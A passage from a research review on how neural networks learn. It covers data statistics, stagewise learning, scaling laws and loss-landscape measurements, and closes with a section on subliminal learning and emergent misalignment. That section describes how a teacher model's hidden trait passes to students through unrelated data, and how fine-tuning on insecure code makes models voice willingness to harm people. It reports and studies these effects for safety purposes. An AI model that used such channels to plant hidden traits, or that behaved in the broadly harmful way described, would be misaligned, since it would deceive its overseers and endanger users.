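This account resembles the trade-off between accuracy and complexity that Carroll and others used to explain fading in-context learning. Unlike in the linear theory, the preferred feature here depends on the number of examples, not on how long training lasts. Training longer on a fixed dataset would distinguish the two. The description length also depends on the learner, since a feature that one architecture extracts easily may be hard for another to extract. The test used images, and a language model has far more candidate features, most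 of which nobody has listed.

### Does a theory of data matter more than a theory of networks?

Several of these results suggest that it does. Very different architectures pass through the same n-gram stages, and transformers of different designs have learning curves with the same predicted slope. In the earlier comparison of six optimisers on GPT models, what a model predicted well also depended more on the source of its training data than on the optimiser.

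But word counts alone don't determine what a network learns. An older word-embedding method used the same counts as Karkada and colleagues' method but factorised the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. It scored 8.4 per cent on the analogy test, against 66.3 per cent for M. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur, so the older method uses most of its capacity on them. Karkada and colleagues arrived at M by analysing how word2vec trains.

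Changing the network or the optimiser can also change the outcome of training on the same data. Shallow networks can't learn deep hierarchies efficiently, and Muon can reverse the strong-first order. Cagnetta and colleagues note that convolutional networks need less data than transformers in some artificial hierarchical tasks. A theory of data may therefore explain most of the differences among similar language models, but a theory of training is needed to identify which statistics of the data matter for which networks.

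### What to measure in a corpus

To predict what a language model will learn first, researchers would need at least four kinds of measurement:

- how strongly each token predicts the next, with common tokens counted as often as the training loss counts them
- how quickly correlations and uncertainty fall with distance
- how often each task or fact appears, and whether its examples are spread out or come in bursts
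- which patterns involve several tokens at once, and how much simpler patterns help a network find them

The first two are practical, since Karkada and colleagues could build and factorise M for a 10,000-word vocabulary in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The third requires someone to decide what counts as a task.

Forecasting the order in which a network learns patterns is much harder with language data than with Gaussian data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs but a trillion possible triples, most of which never occur even in a large corpus. Theories of two-layer networks also imply that the next pattern to emerge depends on the errors left after earlier patterns are learned. Corpus counts could therefore forecast the start of training, but forecasting later stages would require a model of what the network has already learned.

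## Scale: smooth loss curves and stages in larger models

Deep linear networks and small attention models often learn in visible steps, but the loss of a large language model falls along a smooth curve, close to a power law. Large models could still learn in steps, because many small steps at different times add up to a smooth curve.

### How steps add up to a power law

Take a two-layer linear network in which the k-th strongest mode has strength k^(−a), where a is a constant greater than one half. Each mode adds the square of its strength to the loss until the network learns it, and the learning time is inversely proportional to the strength. Ignoring logarithms, and with a suitable unit of time, the network learns mode k at time k^a. By time t it has learned about the first t^(1/a) modes. The remaining loss is the sum of k^(−2a) over all the later modes, which is approximately

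L(t) ≈ t^(−(2a−1)/a) / (2a − 1)

For a = 1 this is 1/t. The steps in that case quickly become too small to see:

| Mode learned | Time | Loss afterwards | Share of the remaining loss removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 10th | 10 | 0.095 | 9.5% |
| 100th | 100 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The later steps also overlap, because each mode takes time to climb. If every mode starts at 0.000001 and τ = 1, the first two modes reach half strength at t = 6.9 and t = 13.1, and their climbs from 10 to 90 per cent take 2.2 and 4.4, so these two steps are easy to see. Around the hundredth mode, successive modes reach half strength only about 4 time units apart, but each climb takes 220, so about fifty modes are climbing at once.

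A smooth curve doesn't confirm stepwise learning either. Suppose each mode's error instead shrinks exponentially from the start, at a rate proportional to k^(−a), as in ordinary linear regression on inputs with unequal variances. No mode then has a plateau, yet the total loss falls with the same exponent, (2a−1)/a. Researchers have to measure individual patterns or skills to tell the two cases apart.

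### Skills that appear one at a time

In 2023, Michaud and others proposed the quantisation hypothesis, which treats what a network learns as a collection of discrete skills, or "quanta", whose frequencies in the data follow a power law. In this picture, the network acquires each skill abruptly, starting with the most common, but the total loss falls smoothly. Michaud and others did not derive it from the equations of training, but *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) did so for an artificial task called multitask sparse parity.

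Each input in this task has 32 random bits and a label that selects one of several skills. Each skill is to tell whether three particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. Skill k occurs with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. The solvable model has every skill built in and only learns how strongly to use each one. That strength is a product of two weights, so it follows the same sigmoid as a mode in a two-layer linear network, with the skill's frequency in place of the mode's strength. The time to learn skill k is therefore proportional to k^(α+1).

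Each unlearned skill adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency. Summing over the unlearned skills gives a loss that falls as T^(−α/(α+1)) with training time T, and with the same exponent in the number of examples. If the model has room for only N skills, the final loss falls as N^(−α).

A real network has to discover which three bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one constant, which they measured on a two-layer network learning a single skill. The constant makes learning 22 times slower than in the solvable model. They used it to predict when a network would learn each of five skills. With α = 0.6, the predicted times are in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 5.8 : 9.2 : 13.1. The skills emerged at about the predicted times, but each took longer to learn fully than the formula predicts, because some hidden units lagged behind others.

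They also predicted how much data each skill would need. Learning a single skill took about 800 examples of it. The most common of the five skills makes up 59 per cent of the data and the rarest 4.5 per cent, so the training set would need about 1,350 examples in total to teach the most common skill and 17,700 to teach the rarest. Experiments roughly matched this prediction. In a transformer trained on the same task, the skills also emerged at times proportional to k^(α+1).

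The theory's quantitative predictions therefore hold in small nonlinear networks on this task. They imply that a skill can appear suddenly without an unusual change in the total loss, and that we can forecast when it will appear from its frequency and the time a more common skill appeared. But the forecast works because every skill is equally hard, so one constant covers them all. Learning one skill also never helps the network learn another, whereas in the theory of leap complexity, learning simpler terms helps with more complex ones. For language, nobody has a list of skills with their frequencies and difficulties.

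A sudden jump in a test score is also weak evidence of a distinct stage in training. Okawa and others showed that an ability can emerge abruptly when it combines several skills that improve smoothly, because their success rates multiply. In a ten-step task, for example, raising the reliability of each step from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent raises the overall success rate from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

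### Predicting the exponents

Skill models trace the exponent of the loss curve to a power law in the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of language models fix the exponents and that the data mainly change the coefficients. Their formula for the loss is

L = c₁/T^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here T is the sum of the learning rates so far, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The one-third exponent comes from the softmax, whose gradients weaken as a power law when the predictions concentrate on a few tokens. The width term arises because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work and their errors average out.

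The evidence is strongest for the time exponent. Liu and Gore fitted it freely for four Pythia language models, which have public training checkpoints and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and obtained values from 0.31 to 0.37. Two published estimates of the exponent for the amount of data in the 2022 Chinchilla models are 0.28 and 0.37. The width and depth exponents are less certain, partly because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes.

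Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, based on text statistics, gives exponents for the amount of data that are much smaller than one third. With an exponent of one third, ten times as much data would cut the removable loss by about 54 per cent, instead of the 28 to 35 per cent their theory predicts. Liu and Gore suggest that both can be right, with the shallower slope early in training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the steeper one later. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the slopes without fitting them, but tested their predictions on small models. Liu and Gore's exponents match those of larger models, but other researchers had measured these before the theory existed. Neither paper predicted a frontier model's exponent before training.

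The simplest skill model has trouble matching the exponents for data and parameters at once. A data exponent of one third requires α = 0.5, which implies a parameter exponent of 0.5, but Liu and Gore find that one third fits both in the Chinchilla models.

Liu and Gore cite evidence that Muon trains faster than Adam by a constant factor, with a similar power-law exponent. In the idealised version of Muon, a network finishes learning a mode of strength s at time √s, so with mode strengths of 1/k it would finish every mode by t = 1 and its loss would not follow a power law. Gradient noise, which this version omits, might slow the weak modes. Even so, the strong-first order of gradient flow is unlikely to fully explain power laws in models trained with Muon. If general features of the architecture determine the exponents, measuring the exponents gives little information about the order in which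 a model learns.

### Measuring stages with the local learning coefficient

Some researchers look for stages in the geometry of the loss instead of its value. Near a trained network, the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ gives a λ of 1/4, and a weight that has no effect adds 0. With two weights and a loss of (u + v)², changes to u and v that cancel leave the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A low λ therefore means the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

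Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained weights w*, favouring samples with low loss:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. An extra term keeps the samples near w*.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training two transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

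| Model | Stage ends at step | Change in coefficient | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | +26.4 | Learned two-word statistics |
| Language | 6,500 | +22.5 | Learned common longer sequences; began using token positions |
| Language | 8,500 | −1.6 | Formed heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 17,000 | +8.6 | Formed induction heads; began learning in context |
| Language | 50,000 | +1.8 | Nothing found |
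| Regression | 1,000 | +21.4 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 | +149 | Began learning in context |
| Regression | 126,000 | −12.3 | Became worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 320,000 | −44.1 | Became worse still on such inputs; many normalisation weights fell to zero |
| Regression | 500,000 | +3.6 | Nothing found |

The language model's first two stages match the n-gram order that Michaelov and colleagues found in much larger models. The third and fourth stages of the regression run are perhaps more useful for safety. During these stages, the network became less reliable on unusual inputs, and the coefficient showed a change that was barely visible in the loss, which fell by only 0.12, compared with 2.21 in the second stage.

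The regression transformer acquired in-context learning within a single stage. The coefficient did not level off between heads. It might have done so if the heads had learned one at a time, as the theory of linear attention predicts. But this transformer had feed-forward layers, which the theory omits, so the result is not a clean test of the theory.

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated the runs from other random starts. They call the evidence linking geometry to development suggestive and do not claim that one causes the other. Because they chose the stage boundaries first and then searched many measurements for a match, some matches could be coincidental. The coefficient is also strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network still in training has not reached.

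### Attempts on larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values the model needed grew linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimate measures some kind of complexity, but Urdshals and colleagues did not use it to search for stages.

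*Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Hoogland and his colleague Daniel Murfet, introduces their method with the claim that it has identified phase changes in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper by Urdshals and colleagues covers models of about that size and reports no such phase changes. In the interview, Murfet says nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in large models, so researchers need finer measurements than the overall loss.

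In the most demanding test so far, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry of the loss tracks a known circuit in Pythia-1B. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )", which the model learned gradually and only in part. By removing or altering components, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers as the circuit. They then measured how steeply the loss rises around each component's weights at all 154 public checkpoints.

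When this steepness changed between checkpoints, the effect of removing the component tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. At the final checkpoint, the ranking of components by estimated coefficient agreed fairly well with their ranking by the effect of removal (a correlation of 0.64). For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

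Ji and colleagues also found that, at this scale, the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. A stronger pull towards the trained weights kept the predictions intact but left the estimate with almost no information about the model. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a much wider region than the immediate surroundings of the trained weights.

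In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied a related method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers and so guides the training of other models. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers even when they are wrong. The researchers sampled parameter settings near the trained ones to estimate how emphasising each training example would change this bias, then retrained the model with the examples reweighted. Its accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on cases where style favoured the wrong answer, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent where style favoured the right one. The same example weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so the intervention transferred across sizes. However, it came from measurements on a trained network rather than a toy model's equations, and it concerned reward models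 rather than stages of pretraining.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happens. Researchers have only looked back after training and matched transitions to known events.

### Structure across sizes and training runs

Small models would be a better guide to large ones if both formed the same structures. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for shared structure in Pythia models. They took 780,000 tokens in context and estimated how each attention head in a 14-million-parameter model would respond if a given token became slightly more common in the data. Tokens that produced similar responses formed 510 clusters, such as words that start sentences and exponents in mathematical expressions. The clusters remained coherent in models up to a hundred times larger, with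 1.4 billion parameters.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters with modes of the data, much as in a linear network. Here the modes come from a matrix of the probabilities of every next token in every context. A model should respond weakly to a mode at first and more strongly once it has formed structure for that mode. But the full probabilities are unknown, so researchers can't compute the modes directly and can't yet use the theory to predict when each structure will form.

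Training runs that start from different random weights can also reach the same structure. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers on sequences in which each of four symbols depends only on the previous one. The trained networks had almost unrelated weights, but each relied on three of its 64 internal dimensions, and the information in those dimensions was nearly identical across networks. Transformers trained on modular addition all learned to use rotations, but with different frequencies. This fits the earlier result that the random initial weights can determine which frequencies a network learns first.

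Schiffman also studied six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single internal direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and reversing the model's activity along that direction reversed the choice. Since this task has only two outcomes, one shared direction is not very surprising. The models also shared a structure with several dimensions for the harder task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. All of these measurements were made after training, so they don't show that the models learned in the same order.

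*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) followed one structure during the training of sixteen transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters. The transformers learned to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state, and a linear readout can recover these probabilities from a trained transformer's activations. Over 10 million training steps, both the reducible loss and the error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as power laws. In this case the structure improved smoothly, so the smooth loss curve did not hide a series of steps.

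In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the error in the probabilities eventually rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts varied only the length of training, not the size of the model, and notes that the results don't establish whether better internal probabilities caused the lower loss.

### The gap to frontier models

The evidence about stages comes from much smaller models than the evidence about finished structure. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives a sense of the distance:

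| Measurement | Largest model | How many times larger Kimi K3 is |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in the coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | 3 million | 930,000 |
| Geometry compared with a known circuit (Ji and colleagues) | 1 billion | 2,800 |
| Coefficient compared with compressibility (Urdshals and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 410 |
| N-gram phases in behaviour (Michaelov and colleagues) | 12 billion | 230 |
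| Shared structure in finished models (Schiffman) | 32 billion | 90 |

Closing this gap requires checkpoints saved during training. The Pythia project published 154 for each model, closely spaced at the start of training and then one every thousand steps. The companies that train frontier models are the ones in a position to save and study such checkpoints. Publishing a model's final weights isn't enough, because they don't show the order in which the model learned.

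Companies would also need to save checkpoints early and often. The first stage in Hoogland and colleagues' language model ended at step 900, so checkpoints taken every thousand steps would have missed it. Repeating Ji and colleagues' measurements on Kimi K3 would take a lot of compute, since it has 8,928 attention heads to Pythia-1B's 128. A first test that needs less compute would be to count how often many separate skills of similar difficulty occur in the training data, then score saved checkpoints on each skill. If the solvable skill model transfers, a skill that is ten times rarer should take about ten times as long to appear.

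## Two safety tests: subliminal learning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. It has produced two surprising results that researchers can use to test simplified theory in language models.

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from teacher-generated data that do not mention the trait. In 2025, Cloud and others reported making a teacher favour a particular animal, having it generate lists of numbers, and training a student on those lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

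In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and others found it, also in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked unrelated questions.

### Why fine-tuning may be easier to model

Pretraining starts from random weights and has to build every feature. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain many features, and it may move them only a little. If the movement is small enough, the outputs change in proportion to it:

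f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ lists the starting weights, and J(x) contains the sensitivity of each output to each weight on input x. This is called the lazy regime.

A mode in a two-layer linear network shows why the starting point matters. If pretraining has brought the mode's weight in each layer to 1, its overall strength, the product of the two weights, is also 1. Fine-tuning that raises the strength to 1.1 increases each weight to about 1.05, so the sensitivities change by only 5 per cent. If pretraining instead left both weights at 0.01, raising the strength to 1 multiplies the sensitivities by 100. The approximation should therefore work when fine-tuning adjusts features the model already has, and fail when fine-tuning has to build new ones.

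A stronger claim is that a single linear approximation holds for a whole fine-tuning run, not just for one small step. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) tested this in a version of subliminal learning that is unusually easy to measure. Chen, Ding and colleagues froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained only a steering vector, a list of 3,584 numbers added to the residual stream in most layers. The teacher's vector made the teacher favour an animal. The student had to recover this vector from lists of numbers that the teacher generated.

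Under the linear approximation, the student recovers each direction of the vector at its own rate. After k steps with learning rate η, the recovered share is

1 − (1 − ηλ)^k

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the model's predictions on the lists. With η = 0.01, the student recovers 65 per cent of a direction with λ = 10 after ten steps, but only 1 per cent of a direction with λ = 0.1. After 1,000 steps the shares are 100 and 63 per cent. Strong directions come first, as in deep linear networks, but there are no plateaus because the student trains only one vector.

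In one run, the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on 500 lists. The vector it reached had a cosine similarity of 0.969 with the predicted one, where 1 means the same direction. The student recovered the weakest directions somewhat more slowly than predicted.

Subliminal learning experiments normally use sampled tokens instead of full probabilities, which adds noise. The linear theory implies that this noise eventually has a variance of about 1/(Nλ) in each direction, where N is the number of training tokens. Because the noise is largest in the weak directions, early stopping should help, as it does in linear networks, and more data should allow longer training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the best stopping point rose from 100 updates to 190, 330, 560 and 880 as the number of lists was repeatedly doubled from 500 to 8,000. In this setting, a few hundred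 lists contain enough information to identify the trait, but thousands more are needed to average out the noise.

This is good quantitative evidence, but the experiment was set up in a way that suited the theory. Chen and colleagues limited the length of the teacher's vector to keep the model close to linear, and one vector is far simpler than a change to all the weights. They leave open whether the same account holds for ordinary fine-tuning.

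### A theorem about a shared start

Cloud and others proved a theorem that needs the linear approximation only for one small step. Its core, as Zhang and Chen (2026) restate it in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, is a short calculation:

1. The teacher and student start with identical weights, θ₀. The teacher learns a trait, which moves its weights to θ₀ + Δ.
2. On some unrelated input, this movement changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ.
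3. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ.
4. The inner product of the student's movement with the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖². This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative.

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the input is. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small step down a "trait loss", the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

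However, the guarantee can be very weak. For example, if a model has three weights and one output, with J = (1, 2, 0), and the teacher moves by Δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0.2), the teacher's output changes by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.01, 0.02, 0). Its second weight moves opposite to the teacher's and its third doesn't move at all, but the inner product of the two movements is still positive, at 0.001.

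If the student and teacher start from different weights, step 3 fails. Their sensitivities differ, and the gap between their outputs reflects their different starting weights as well as the trait, so the inner product can have either sign. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between such models.

### Tests on handwritten digits

Cloud and others also built a small version of subliminal learning. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no labels. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits through the first ten outputs. The student then trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's extra outputs. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, it also learns to recognise digits.

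The theorem covers only the first step of this training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied whole runs of about 300 steps. Over 100 random starts, the students reached an average accuracy of 55 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. At each step, they compared the direction of weight change that would best match the extra outputs with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78 per cent of steps.

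Kitkana and Arora tested whether this slight agreement mattered. Whenever the two directions agreed, they subtracted the part of the update that would improve digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny first-order effect, repeated over many steps, therefore explains the transfer in this network.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived a more detailed account with a kernel, building on Ren and Sutherland's 2025 work on the dynamics of fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher takes one step on a digit image and the student takes one step on a noise image. The student's digit outputs then change by approximately

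−ηη_T · MMᵀ∇ℓ, where M = W_z K W_hᵀ

Here η and η_T are the student's and teacher's learning rates, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs. The kernel K measures how a change learned on the noise image affects the last hidden layer's response to the digit image. W_z and W_h are the final weights for the digit outputs and the extra outputs. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of the form MMᵀ never turns it by more than 90 degrees, so the student's digit outputs can't move against the direction that lowers the teacher's loss.

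The formula implies that the transfer must pass through the hidden layer that both sets of outputs share. Li and colleagues checked this by freezing parts of the student:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, everything trains | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the shared hidden layer trains | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the final weights of the extra outputs train | 8.4% |
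| Different start, everything trains | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

The formula also implies that no more directions can pass to the student than there are extra outputs. Accuracy rose sharply as the number of extra outputs grew from one to ten, then levelled off. The student also learned more from random noise than from real digit images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating more of the hidden layer's directions. The results fit the theory well, but the theory was partly a response to patterns researchers had already seen. The extension to many steps also assumes that the terms without a guaranteed sign average out.

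Zhang and Chen found a point at which the linear approximation breaks down. When they increased the teacher's learning rate, the student's accuracy rose and then fell. A teacher that has moved further from the shared starting point gives a stronger signal, but eventually it is so far away that the sensitivities at that point no longer describe it.

They also found that there can be almost no transfer even when the student and teacher share a starting point. They trained networks on both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the teacher's earlier weights and matched only its digit outputs. Small convolutional networks passed on practically none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network passed on 41 per cent. Zhang and Chen used the linear approximation to calculate how much of the teacher's relevant change was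 visible in its digit outputs. They got about zero for the convolutional networks and 11 per cent for the fully connected one, which ranks them correctly but underestimates the transfer in the fully connected network.

### Transfer without a shared start

Li and colleagues call it a strict prerequisite for subliminal learning that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026) agree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the trait travelled through meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that arbitrary connections shared by the two models help to carry the trait,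 but the experiment didn't test models that start from different weights.

The case for necessity rested on the theorem and on experiments in which transfer between independently initialised models failed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this claim with far more runs. They used small language models, mainly 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia and 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, that differed in their initial weights, pretraining data order or pretraining corpus.

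The researchers trained students on a teacher's numbers and measured the probability that each named the teacher's favourite animal. They trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. They then counted the students that scored higher than every control, and measured how far each of these was above its own matched control:

| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
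|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |

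Even when both properties differed in Pythia, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance, more than 586 would do so only 5 per cent of the time. Traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, but a shared start makes it much stronger. The typical gain between unrelated Pythia models was under one percentage point, although the largest was 61. Many of the strongest results across Pythia models also required long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, a problem that hardly arose in OLMo.

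The digit network was probably misleading because it leaves out pretraining. Its extra outputs have no training of their own, so what they encode depends almost entirely on the random initialization. A language model learns to predict numbers from text, and two models trained on similar text may form some of the same associations between numbers and other words.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues also points to pretraining. They took checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining and trained both a teacher and a student from each one. Transfer was weak at early checkpoints and then rose sharply, even though the teachers learned the preference almost perfectly at every checkpoint. The theorem can't explain this rise, because it applies whenever the teacher and student start from the same checkpoint, as they did here. When they paired teachers and students from different checkpoints, they found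 that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one developed at different times.

To test what in the numbers carries the preference, they also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. These draws kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In earlier experiments by other researchers, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger models. The signal may therefore take different forms in different models.

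Sharing a starting point with the teacher gave no consistent advantage to students that learned from the teacher's full token probabilities on text the students had written. But those probabilities cover animal names, so part of this transfer is ordinary distillation of a visible preference. When students learned from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer. Almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter Pythia taught a 410-million-parameter one.

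### What the theorem does not predict in language models

The theorem holds for any choice of trainable weights and any input, but transfer in language models depends strongly on both. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank correction to each matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at much lower and much higher ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

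The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained and tested with Qwen's default prompt named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers. When Nief and colleagues removed the prompt at test time, this fell to 13 per cent, close to the original model's 9 per cent.

Not all of these findings generalise. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama students named the target animal almost every time. The theorem is compatible with all these results, because it rules out only movement away from the teacher over a small step and doesn't determine how large the effect will be.

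Li and colleagues' kernel theory predicts more specifically that unconstrained inputs should transmit traits better than specialised ones. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, they varied the prompts given to the teacher model with the cat preference. Students named the cat in 91 per cent of answers after training on responses to random numbers, 63 per cent for random gibberish and 34 per cent for medical questions, compared with about 3 per cent without the trait. The low result for medical questions fits the prediction. The gap between numbers and gibberish is harder to explain, because gibberish seems at least as unconstrained as numbers.

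Researchers also disagree about what the student learns. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while a prompted teacher wrote the data nearly eliminated the transfer, and adding it to an unprompted model was enough to produce data that transmitted the trait. Hadley and Gultepe, however, saw students imitate a fixed vector only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference just as well without imitating one. Chen and colleagues' near-linear model, which recovers one vector, may therefore describe only some cases of subliminal learning.

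A safety measure called "liminal training" also had different effects in the two kinds of network. It penalises the student for departing from its original outputs, with a penalty that weakens during training. Yanagisawa and others reported that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In the digit network, Kitkana and Arora found that it only reduced average accuracy from 55 to 49 per cent, because the student caught up as the penalty weakened. Developers who tested the measure only on the toy network would have underestimated its effect on language models.

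### Misalignment after the task is learned

Subliminal learning has a theorem that gives at least the sign of the effect, but the evidence on emergent misalignment is mostly experimental. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code. They trained matching models on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from the general effects of fine-tuning. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

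Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Three other models did so in only one. Larger models were generally affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, though the few models above 200 billion parameters account for most of this trend.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 40 steps of training. For each affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then:

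| Model and run | Last checkpoint without detected misalignment | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 1 | Step 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, run 2 | Step 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 1 | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, run 2 | Step 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. Misalignment appeared late relative to learning the task, but not always late in training. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it appeared after a fifth of the run. GPT-4o's checkpoints aren't available, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut its learning rate to 3 per cent of the default. The difference in alignment score between the insecure and secure models fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept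 98 per cent of its task performance.

A checkpoint without detected misalignment may still be unsafe. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code.

Early stopping also failed on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all became misaligned on the same test sentences, on average less than 40 per cent of the way through training. No model could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90 per cent of the skill. This may be partly because many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so they are close to what the models learned from the medical data. The models began giving false answers to general knowledge questions later, and early stopping prevented this in four of the six cases examined.

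### Is the general solution easier to learn?

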